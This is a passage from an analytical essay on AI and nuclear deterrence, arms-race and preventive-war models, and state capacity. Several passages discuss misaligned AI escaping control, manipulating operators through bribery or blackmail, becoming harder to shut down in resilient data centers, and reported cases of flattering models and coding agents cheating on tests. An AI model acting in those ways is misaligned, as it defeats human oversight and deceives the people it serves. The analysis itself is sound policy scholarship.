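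Verifying such a number would be extremely difficult. It would take about 6,000 tests without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the miss rate was below one in 2,000, and nobody can run even one realistic test against a rival's whole arsenal. This is a large part of Fearon's argument. A first strike involves thousands of uncertain steps, happens once, and can only be simulated beforehand, so its planners can't learn from faults in daily operation as the operators of other very complicated systems, such as air traffic control, do. AI might produce better simulations, but its owners would have trouble telling them from badly misleading ones. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president might well doubt the claim, and acting on it would put American cities at risk if it were wrong.

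The calculation's weak point is its assumption that outcomes are independent. If all 100 attacks succeeded or failed together, a 99 percent chance of destroying each target would also be a 99 percent chance of destroying them all. A command system can link outcomes this way. If a cyberattack had a 90 percent chance of preventing all surviving weapons from being launched, the chance of no retaliation would rise from 37 to about 94 percent. That makes the command system a more tempting target than any one submarine. This is also why letters of last resort matter so much, since they let a submarine retaliate even if everything else in the system has failed.

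Shared failures can also ruin the attacker's plan. If one AI model locates all 100 targets and there is a 10 percent chance that some new kind of decoy fools it, the attacker's chance of destroying them all can't exceed 90 percent, no matter how well the model did in tests. If the decoy worked, several weapons would probably survive, not just one. The attacker's success therefore depends mostly on how likely these shared failures are, and an attacker would have very little data on that.

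Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, takes a stronger position than Fearon. His book *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023) deals partly with sensor fusion, the combining of readings from many kinds of sensors into one picture of where everything is. In Fearon's summary, Geist argues that results in theoretical computer science imply that the sensor fusion needed for a splendid first strike is intractable. The computation grows so fast with the size of the problem that even a superintelligence couldn't finish it, and defenders can always make it harder by adding decoys. Karadeniz (2025), in a review also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, reports that Geist concludes total awareness of the battlefield is unreachable.

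Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far, and his caution seems right. Proofs of intractability usually concern exact answers to the hardest versions of a problem, and computers often find good approximate answers to the versions that come up in practice. But an attacker who needs 99.95 percent can't settle for a rough approximation, and an opponent with decoys will try to make the problem as hard as possible. Geist's argument gives reason to expect great difficulty, but it doesn't prove that nobody could ever succeed.

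Some strategists also think a first strike could be useful without being perfect. Most academics think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the United States. The US government has long favored "damage limitation" because it sees losing two cities as very different from losing 20. In Fearon's auction, a state that expects to lose two cities can credibly bid higher than one that expects to lose 20. AI could therefore change who backs down in a crisis without making a splendid first strike possible. Fearon considers partial improvements like this, but he expects rivals to take countermeasures and thinks a premeditated attack would remain unlikely. He is probably right about the attack, but his argument is less reassuring about crisis bargaining, which depends on the damage each side expects. The evidence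 on either side is limited because, as RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* acknowledges, nuclear theory rests on a few historical crises and some models and war games.

### The Calvinball objection

Fearon thinks that discussions of AGI and nuclear weapons can easily turn into "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. For example, someone supposes that AGI could take over a rival's command system, and Fearon answers that the rival should air-gap it. They then suppose that AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system. Fearon admits he has no answer to that, but he doubts nuclear weapons would be among our top five problems if it happened. If they suppose a perfect missile shield, he suggests smuggling weapons in. If they suppose that AGI could detect all smuggling, he replies, "That would really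 be something."

Fearon objects that there would be no way to choose a policy if AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow. The only rational course would be to destroy AI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Even racing for such powers wouldn't make sense, because nobody could safely trust their own government with them. Fearon would rather start by asking what a superintelligence could not do. It couldn't travel faster than light. It couldn't predict an attack that a general chooses by tossing a coin in private, because it wouldn't have the necessary information. It also couldn't reliably predict whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028. And a brilliant weapon design would still need factories, budgets and the cooperation of many people who disagree with one another.

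Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. They suggest that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them.

They are right about the logic, but their reply only partly answers Fearon's argument. He doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence, which is different from saying that one is unlikely. Some of the limits he describes also don't depend on what people can imagine. Gorillas couldn't have listed the limits of human power, but we know some limits that apply to any intelligence. For example, no intelligence can read the result of a coin toss that hasn't happened yet.

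Fearon's argument is weaker against the threats his limits don't exclude. Bribing, deceiving or blackmailing people breaks no law of physics, and human spies do it regularly. He treats this mostly as "mind control", which sounds fanciful, but an AI might not need to control a whole nuclear force. If it corrupted a few people who maintained a shared communications system, it could cause the kind of linked failure that matters so much in the arithmetic. Researchers can study how much an AI could achieve by persuasion, so it doesn't belong in the same category as faster-than-light travel.

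The two sides are also worried about different things. Fearon shows how hard it would be for a state to become confident enough to risk its own cities. An AI that had escaped human control might not care about those cities. It wouldn't need a 95 percent chance of avoiding retaliation, and it might have no interest in conquering territory. Fearon's argument is strong against the idea that a country could dominate its nuclear rivals simply by getting AGI first, but it gives much less reason to feel safe from the AI itself.

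### AI inside nuclear command

Geist argues that AI could have a huge effect on deterrence even if retaliatory forces stay safe. One reason is that governments may use AI in their own nuclear systems. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists five parts of nuclear command: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. AI could influence any of these without the authority to launch a missile.

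Early warning is the most worrying case. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction and told his superiors so. Horowitz explains why a machine-learning system could make such errors harder to catch. It would have to learn from simulated attacks, since there is no large record of real ones, and an enemy might hack or deceive it. A government that trusted it might employ fewer watch officers, and those who remained could suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgment in place of one's own. Horowitz also gives reasons to worry less. Militaries want their systems to work and dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons, and faster detection could give leaders more time to think.

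He expects the danger to depend on how secure a government thinks its second strike is. A confident government has little reason to take risks with AI, but one that fears losing its second strike may be tempted to automate. Perimeter and North Korea both fit this pattern. North Korea stated in 2022 that if an attack endangered its command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". Two cases are not much evidence, but the reasoning is plausible. It also means that AI could be dangerous merely by appearing to threaten a country's retaliatory forces. Winter-Levy writes that a frightened government might, for example, let lower-ranking officers launch weapons, communicate less with its forces, or drive its missile trucks faster. Each step would make the second strike more secure but also make an accident more likely. The same fear could also tempt a government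 into preventive war.

Automated retaliation can both strengthen and weaken deterrence. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, notes that deterrence requires reassurance as well as threats, because a rival must believe it will be safe if it holds back. Automation can make a threat more believable. But if nobody is sure that people can stop the system, the rival has less reason to think that restraint will protect it.

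The United States, Britain, France and China have said they will keep AI out of key decisions about using nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control in November 2024. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions or on how to hold one another to it. It is often unclear whether the pledges cover AI that assesses early warnings or recommends targets. A president could decide to launch because one AI system reported an attack, choose from options drawn up by another, and arguably still keep the promise.

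Misalignment would add a danger that Cold War planners never faced, because the doomsday machines they feared might launch by accident had no goals of their own. The Modern War Institute essay considers a superintelligent system that helps run a country's nuclear forces while rivals feed it false data to protect their submarines. If the system's safeguards depended on an accurate picture of the world, the false data could weaken them. Rivals might therefore agree to leave certain systems alone. This is speculation, and the essay describes no experiment that tests it. But it identifies a real conflict between two kinds of safety, because the deception that keeps a country's weapons hidden could make the AI looking for them harder to control.

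## Arms races and preventive war over AI

A government that fears a rival's AI can try to develop its own faster, or attack before the rival's is finished. IR scholars study the first response as arms racing and the second as preventive war. Both depend on what leaders expect AI to do, so either could happen even if Fearon is right that AI won't undo nuclear deterrence.

### Is there a race?

An arms race, in the strict sense, is a contest in which rivals build up their military forces unusually fast, each in response to the other. The Anglo-German race to build dreadnoughts is an example, but two hostile countries that replace old tanks at the usual rate are not in an arms race.

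*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by Paul Scharre of CNAS, argues that AI competition is not an arms race by this standard. Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI makes up roughly 1 percent of the US defense budget, and he described an "adoption competition" that will favor whichever organization is best at using the technology.

Low military spending doesn't settle whether there is an AI arms race, because private companies pay for most AI development and a government can adapt what they build. But it is hard to say who is winning, or what the contest is. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, points out that these companies are after profit, and that there are enough statistics on AI to support almost any story if they are chosen skillfully.

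Scharre still sees a danger that militaries will skimp on testing and deploy unsafe systems if they believe they are in a race. He had already argued in *Foreign Affairs* (2019) that this was a greater danger to each country than falling behind.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argues that American actors largely built the story of a race with China to superintelligence, and that there is little evidence of a comparable effort in Beijing. American talk of a race is easy to document, since the White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. China's aims are harder to establish. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first, stealing what it could, and expecting to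 put the technology to better use. Two other contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign that the two countries are approaching parity, but the quality of Chinese models doesn't show what the government wants them for.

The United States and China are clearly competing over AI, but perhaps not with the same goal. RAND (2026) describes a "pentathlon" of five related races, including one to develop AGI, one to gain military power from AI and one to adopt it throughout the economy. A country could lead in the first and trail in the others. But even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about how the story of a race began, it can be self-fulfilling. American leaders who believe it may speed up AI development, and Chinese leaders may then respond to that speedup.

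### Racing with less care

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus care. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI is safe, and an unsafe AI causes a disaster for everyone.

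A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity" toward the winner. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have enmity at 1, and each has a random capability between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a care level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader can set its care level no higher than its lead. A leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a care level of 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80 percent. The average lead is one-third, so the average chance of disaster is two-thirds.

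This race is more dangerous when teams know where they stand, because a team that is just behind can see that cutting one more corner would put it in front. A team that doesn't know its position gains less, on average, from each corner it cuts. Lower enmity reduces the danger, and if it fell to 0.4, the same lead of 0.2 would allow a care level of 0.5. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find that adding teams can increase the danger.

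### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, think the earlier model doesn't explain why anyone would invest in a race. In their model, two identical countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less attention to reducing risk. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives a payoff of A. The other adopts the technology later and receives B.

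If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which stands for shared dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war.

Abraham and colleagues give only algebra, so the numbers here are an illustration. Let A be 100, B be 40 and x be 30 percent. The expected payoffs then depend on the shared cost:

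| | Shared cost of 5 | Shared cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both keep to the baseline** | 70 each | 70 each |
| **Only one accelerates** | 77 for the faster country, 53 for the slower | 62 for the faster country, 38 for the slower |
| **Both accelerate** | 65 each | 50 each |

With a shared cost of 5, this is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. By accelerating, a country gets 77 instead of 70 if its rival keeps to the baseline, and 65 instead of 53 if its rival accelerates too. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 65 each, although they could have had 70.

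With a shared cost of 20, a country prefers to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back (70 versus 62), but still prefers to accelerate if it expects its rival to accelerate (50 versus 38). This is a coordination game, like Jervis's stag hunt. The countries can cooperate if each trusts the other to hold back.

The game changes when c exceeds (0.5 − x) × (A − B), the average gain from being the only country to accelerate. Here that gain is 0.2 × 60, or 12. A country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back too is greater than 12 divided by c. That threshold is 60 percent with a shared cost of 20 and 12 percent with a shared cost of 100, so leaders who thought the danger was very large could cooperate with a rival they barely trusted.

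*Nuclear fallacy*, an essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a much bleaker situation, a "suicide region" in which both governments know AGI is unsafe but are even more afraid of the other side getting it. In the model, this would make B, the value of coming second, disastrously low. If B were −900 instead of 40, acceleration would remain the dominant choice until the shared cost passed 200, twice the value of winning. Abraham and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the second country also benefits from AGI. Much of the disagreement about racing is about how bad it would be to lose.

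The model also depends heavily on the assumption that once one country has accelerated, a second one adds no risk. Because of this assumption, a country always wants to match a rival who races, however high c is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption could be wrong. If a second racer added more than 12 to the expected loss, each country would do better to keep to the baseline even while its rival raced. This seems possible, since two rushed projects give misaligned systems two chances to escape.

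### What repetition changes

Countries make decisions about AI every year, so in the second version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries choose a pace of development in each round. AGI has a fixed probability of arriving in each round, and the game ends when it does. Until then, both countries earn returns from ordinary progress. Either country can punish the other for cheating by accelerating permanently.

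Suppose the shared cost is 5, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. In each round before AGI arrives, each country receives 5 if both keep to the baseline and 3 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone receives 6. If the chance of AGI in each round is 10 percent, steady cooperation is worth 115, and cheating once and then taking the punishment is worth about 96. If the chance is 50 percent, cooperation is worth 75 and cheating is worth 75.5. Cooperation therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI approaches, because there is less time left to punish cheating. Punishment also works only if countries can detect cheating.

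In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repeated play. In his first game, the United States and China can cooperate or sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but sabotage is each side's dominant strategy. He then adds sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems.

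Root agrees with Abraham and colleagues that a large enough shared danger can make restraint rational. But nobody knows the real value of c, the shared cost, and the models assume that both countries see the same payoffs. If Washington thinks the shared cost is 20 and Beijing thinks it is 5, Beijing will accelerate regardless of what Washington does, and Washington will follow once it realizes this. Persuading both governments that the risk is real may therefore matter as much as how large the risk is.

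### Why a promise is not enough

Preventive war is similar, except that the state that expects to lose the race uses force to stop it. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asked why two states would fight when war harms both and they could divide what they are fighting over instead. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength.

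Suppose two states are disputing something worth 100 a year for ten years. One state is declining, so it has a 70 percent chance of winning a war today but only a 30 percent chance if it waits a year. The winner takes all the remaining value, and each side loses 100 by fighting. Attacking now is worth 600 to the declining state, which is 70 percent of 1,000, minus the 100 lost by fighting.

If the declining state waits, the rising state might give it the whole 100 in the first year. After that, the rising state has to offer only enough to prevent a war, which is 170 (30 percent of the remaining 900, minus the cost of war). Waiting is worth at most 270, so the declining state attacks.

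Both states would prefer a deal that gave the declining state 65 a year. The declining state would get 650 in total and the rising state 350, compared with the 600 and 200 they could expect from a war today. But a year later, the rising state could expect 530 from a war and only 315 from keeping the deal. Under anarchy, nobody could hold it to the deal, however sincere it was at the start.

Nuclear weapons change the result by making war much more destructive. If the declining state's losses from war were 1,000 instead of 100, attacking would leave it with −300, and it would accept its decline.

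### Who would attack over AGI?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this theory to AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables in their framework from a RAND version of the study:

1. The expected shift in power. The temptation to attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last.
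2. The effectiveness of an attack. Destroying a data center does little good if the rival has fifty more, or if its researchers can rebuild.
3. The costs of an attack, including retaliation and a wider war.
4. The perceived inevitability of conflict. A state that expects its rival to attack or blackmail it later has less to lose by fighting now.

For these to produce a war, leaders would have to believe all at once that AGI will put them at an enemy's mercy, that force can prevent this, and that the fighting won't turn into the general war they fear. After analyzing three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the absolute probability of war is low, but that a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than one to prevent such a monopoly.

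That comparison runs against the usual picture of a desperate laggard bombing the leader's data centers. The framework points to some possible reasons. A laggard would have to attack a rival that may already be stronger, and might do better to spy on it and copy its work. A country that already had AGI might have new means of attack, such as better cyberweapons, and so expect to succeed with fewer losses. It would also know that AGI was possible and what it could do, while a laggard would have to guess. If the United States got AGI first, the American government might therefore be the one most tempted to attack.

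The conclusion about absolute probability rests on theory and on earlier cases of preventive war, none of which involved AI. Other writers think sabotage is much more likely, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on the threat of it. Data centers are possible targets, as Iran showed in March 2026 when it bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But this was not a preventive attack on AI development, and Mueller notes that data centers could also be bombed in a war over Taiwan that had nothing to do with AGI.

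### Is speed or ambiguity the danger?

In a chapter of a joint work with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that if the risk of war depends on what leaders believe about a rival's progress, getting through the uncertain period quickly might be safer. She thinks the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when governments know something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are or what they intend. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

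Kreps also expects AGI itself to help, as "cognitive infrastructure" that could, for example, show leaders how a rival might interpret a blockade. Governments and companies would run their own simulations but share some rules for testing them and reporting the results. Even partial agreement on a move's likely consequences could prevent some miscalculations.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that competition is already making AI companies move too fast and cut corners. By 2025, outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks to test a model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held back a finished model for months. He accepts that companies have become better at testing, but doubts that this explains the whole change, because they kept releasing models with flaws they knew about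 or could easily have found. For example, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and coding systems from several companies cheated on programming problems. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did so.

Brundage expects haste to make four kinds of crisis more likely: an attack by terrorists or criminals using AI, loss of control over an advanced system, a "flash war", and a preemptive war. A flash war would resemble the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, with automated systems on both sides escalating before anyone understood what was happening. He uses "preemptive war" to mean an attack to stop a rival from getting dangerous AI, which Levy would call preventive. Cold War governments had years to develop ideas like mutual assured destruction and set up hotlines, but AI could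 change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

Kreps expected AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been closer to Brundage's timetable. This weakens the case for speeding up, because there is little to gain from shortening an uncertain period that is already short.

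The argument for speed also depends on openness, because Kreps assumes that major governments can follow one another's progress through published test results, computing power and other signals. But countries that race hard have more reason to hide their progress, and a fast secret race would leave them as uncertain as a slow one, with less time to correct mistakes. Kreps recognizes that a government that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't, and suggests that governments open up in small, verifiable steps.

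Openness about AI progress, if governments agreed to it, could make war less likely, because a government that can see its rival is two years from AGI has less reason to panic and attack. But in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams take less care when they can see how close the race is, so openness in a close race could also make a disastrous accident more likely. If the leader were far ahead, openness could reduce both risks, unless the trailing government decided to attack while it still could.

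### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller observes that an attack requires both a motive and a failure of deterrence. Deterrence usually holds, since states have always had plenty of enemies but rarely go to war with each other. He focuses on leaders deciding to attack over AI and sets aside the possibility that AI systems might start wars themselves, which he considers unlikely and avoidable, at least in the near term. His term "preventive attack" covers sabotage, cyberattacks and the assassination of researchers as well as preventive war.

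One approach is deterrence by denial, in which a country can spread out, hide or harden its data centers, or build spares. The country has to pay for these measures in advance, and its enemy can still look for whatever it left unprotected. Mueller also counts a first strike on the enemy's means of attack as denial, but such a strike could start the war that the strategy is supposed to prevent.

A government can also threaten to punish an attacker. The United States and China already have forces that could do severe damage to a country that launched missiles at their data centers. But few people would believe a threat of nuclear war over a damaged power line, and a government can't retaliate for sabotage if it doesn't know who did it. Threatening to do the same damage in return may not work either, because a country that is losing the race might gladly give up its own AI program to stop its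 rival's.

The remaining approach is to make peace look better than attacking. It addresses the commitment problem most directly because it gives a declining state something to look forward to. A rising state could share technology, open projects to foreign partners, or even leave its data centers vulnerable so that a rival knows it can strike later if it has to. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a country that started a disastrous war because its leaders thought the alternative was worse. But a rising state's promises of good treatment are as hard to trust as its other promises, and he thinks they work best when the benefits are continuing and depend on good behavior. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war.

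A country can't fully pursue all three approaches at once. It can't make its data centers both invulnerable and vulnerable enough to reassure rivals, and the forces it needs for retaliation may look like preparations for an attack. Mueller therefore favors measures that don't frighten anyone, such as spare capacity and better ways of tracing sabotage. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power. That is difficult for Washington, because AI companies get much more attention on the subject and attract investment by promising a revolution. Clark sees a related problem, which is that officials need to know how powerful AI may become, but those most convinced of its power may also be the most willing to attack.

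In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States become resilient enough to avoid disaster however AGI develops, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Resilience makes good sense against a foreign attack, but it could be a drawback if the danger came from the AI itself. A network of data centers that can keep running after a missile strike would also be harder to shut down if a misaligned system had taken control of it.

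## State capacity: which countries can turn AI into power

RAND's model of the AI race gives a large payoff to the country that gets AGI first. Many security scholars doubt that being first is worth so much by itself. They study state capacity, a government's ability to turn money, people and technology into the results it wants, and know of many inventors who gained little from their inventions. Officials often agree. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, quotes Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, who said that a feast is no use to someone whose "jaw is wired shut".

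### Money and organizational change

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz uses what he calls adoption-capacity theory to explain who benefits from military innovations. To adopt an innovation, a military needs enough money and the ability to change how it works. How much money it needs depends on the price of the equipment and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. The ability to change is harder to see from outside, but Horowitz expects to find it in militaries that spend money on experiments, define their purpose broadly and are young enough that few internal groups can block a reform.

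Horowitz's theory predicts that a military innovation will spread slowly, and that early adopters will keep their lead for longer, if it requires both a lot of money and major organizational change. Aircraft carriers required both. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by 1941 the United States and Japan had the strongest carrier forces. Carriers were expensive, and navies also had to train pilots, work out new tactics and win over admirals who had built their careers on battleships. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, but a group has to reorganize to use it. The Provisional IRA, which had well-established methods, never adopted it, while some younger groups did.

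What a military needs in order to use AI depends on the purpose. Training a leading model costs more than most defense ministries could afford, but renting one is cheap, so for most militaries the harder part is likely to be organizational change. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, expect early leads to last longer in advanced weapons that combine AI with many other complex systems, because rivals will find these harder to copy. By contrast, rivals can soon copy an application that builds directly on open civilian research, such as image recognition for reconnaissance.

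### Ordinary engineers

Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and work well with other inventions. Ding thinks a country rises by spreading such a technology through many industries faster than its rivals do, whereas in an older theory it rises by dominating an important new industry. Spreading the technology depends more on having many ordinary engineers than on having a few brilliant ones. Ding calls the schools and training programs that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure". In Britain's industrial revolution, it included mechanics' institutes that held lectures at night.

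In the late nineteenth century Germany had a superb chemical industry, but the United States pulled ahead by using machine tools in one industry after another. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American firms made wider use of computers, and US productivity boomed in the 1990s. By the same reasoning, Ding judged the United States better placed than China to benefit from AI, because it was more likely to have computer scientists and AI specialists working throughout its economy.

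*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a debate between Ding and other scholars about his book. David Kang offers a simpler explanation than Ding's, that Japan had too few people to catch up with the United States. China has about four times the population of the United States, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that he compares efficiency as well as size. On his figures, Japan's output per person peaked at around 85 percent of the American level in the early 1990s and its total output reached 71 percent, while China's total output is now around 65 percent. Daniel Drezner objects that the theory is hard to use in advance, because nobody can be sure that a technology is general-purpose until it has spread. The payoff may also take decades, much longer than politicians plan ahead.

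These objections have some force. Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and both a small population and slow diffusion could have held Japan back. Diffusion is also hard to measure while it is happening. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that surveys of AI adoption in the two countries contradict one another, so it is unclear whether China has the diffusion advantage many people credit it with.

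### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

Even a military with plenty of money and engineers has to decide what to do with an AI system's output. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in the *International Security* article *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that AI makes people more important in war. By prediction they mean filling in missing information, such as whether a blurry shape is a truck. By judgment they mean deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. They reason that when AI makes prediction easier, organizations make more predictions and therefore need more good data and more judgment.

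Suppose an AI system estimates a 90 percent chance that a truck carries a rocket launcher. A commander counts destroying a launcher as a gain of 1 and hitting a civilian truck as a loss of 20. On average, firing is worth 0.9 minus 2, or −1.1, so she holds fire. If she counted hitting a civilian truck as a loss of only 5, firing would be worth 0.9 minus 0.5, or 0.4, and she would fire. She can't determine from the sensor data whether the right number is 5 or 20. If the system could correctly put the chance at 99 percent, she would fire with either number, but Goldfarb and Lindsay think war seldom provides data that good.

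Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, an earlier essay, sort military tasks by the data available and the difficulty of the judgments:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: a weapon may pick the wrong target |
| **Difficult judgments** | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning | People do better: strategy and command |

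Armies can automate the ordering of spare parts well because they have years of records on how quickly parts wear out, and everyone agrees that new parts should arrive before stocks run out. Deciding whether to keep fighting for a besieged city is harder to automate because there are few comparable cases and people disagree about what would count as success.

If an army's AI becomes good at solving one problem, a clever enemy will try to change the problem. The enemy might corrupt the data the system learns from, or use disinformation to turn the public and allied governments against the war. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to make wars longer and less decisive.

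### Are AI chips a strategic asset?

Governments that want AI capacity often start by trying to secure computer chips. Ding and Dafoe think officials use the word "strategic" too loosely. To identify which assets deserve a government's highest attention, they define an asset's strategic level as the product of its importance, externality, and nationalization.

- Importance is how useful the asset is to the economy or the military. AI chips score high because developers need huge numbers of them to train and run models.
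- An externality is a cost or benefit that people leave out of their own decisions because it falls on someone else. A company that relies on one foreign chip supplier may save money, but the whole country suffers if a war cuts off the supply.
- Nationalization, which here has nothing to do with government ownership, is the extent to which the effect falls on one country and not on its rivals. Losing access to chips would put a country behind any rival that could still get them. By contrast, basic medical research tends to benefit rivals too.

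Because the test multiplies the three factors, a low score on any one of them can rule an asset out. Machine guns are important in war, but they fail the test because many firms make them. AI chips pass, as nitrates did in the First World War, when the British blockade stopped Germany from importing the Chilean supply it used in explosives.

"Chips" may still be too broad. In 1986 the United States declared its whole machine tool industry strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. The limits also held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, who were making America less dependent on Japan. Ding and Dafoe think officials should have concentrated on the few kinds of tool Japan dominated. By the same logic, a government should worry more about the most advanced AI chips than ordinary ones in washing machines.

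Export controls also involve a trade-off. When Ding and Dafoe wrote, American firms had about half the world market for chipmaking machines, so Washington could hurt China by blocking their sale. But these firms need large sales to stay ahead, and the sales they lost in China could go to competitors in Europe and Japan. Ding and Dafoe also thought that analysts gave chip supply too much attention, and that AI was strategic mainly because it could improve so many parts of an economy. A country with many chips but few organizations able to use them would gain little.

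### What AI agents change

These theories all date from before AI agents could do much skilled work. Goldfarb and Lindsay attribute the AI boom to better machine learning rather than to progress toward AGI. Agents now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write much of the code at the leading AI companies.

Goldfarb and Lindsay argued that a machine could take over a decision only if someone could spell out the right action for each situation in advance. AI agents weaken that part of their argument, because a programmer can now give an agent a general instruction and leave it to make hundreds of small choices about what to build and test. Predictions from sparse data have also improved. According to Pruet and colleagues, AI can now forecast world events about as accurately as experts.

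But software is an unusually favorable case, because an agent can run its code to check whether it works. Pruet and colleagues conclude that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, will solve any problem where people can measure success, given enough data and computing power. In war, people often can't agree on how to measure success, even afterwards. Agents have probably moved much of intelligence and planning into the part of the table where machines do well. They have done much less to settle what a war is for, or how many civilian deaths are too many.

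People may hand over these judgments anyway. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes Wharton research on what the researchers call "cognitive surrender". It found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and rely on them even when they know the model is wrong. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, sees a similar danger in military headquarters, where AI can quickly produce a plausible plan that hides the choices someone has to make. According to a U.S. Department of Defense volume on military AI (2026), the central challenge is deciding when commanders should trust a machine's conclusions. The human bottleneck could therefore disappear because officers stop exercising judgment, even if machines have become no better at it.

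AI agents are a bigger challenge to Ding's theory. Unlike a steam engine, an AI system can teach people to use it, write the software that connects it to older systems, and do some of the engineering itself. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, in the debate with Ding, ask whether AI might be unique because it can drive its own diffusion. If it can, a country short of engineers could rent AI agents to do the work. Broad engineering skill would then matter less, and chips would matter more than Ding and Dafoe thought, because a country could use them to run more agents.

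So far, companies are adopting agents more slowly than this suggests. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026) cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter said they used agents at least moderately, and only one in five said they had a mature system for governing them. These figures show that a technology's ability to do a job is not enough to get it adopted, though they are too early to show how widely agents will eventually spread.

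### Getting people to agree

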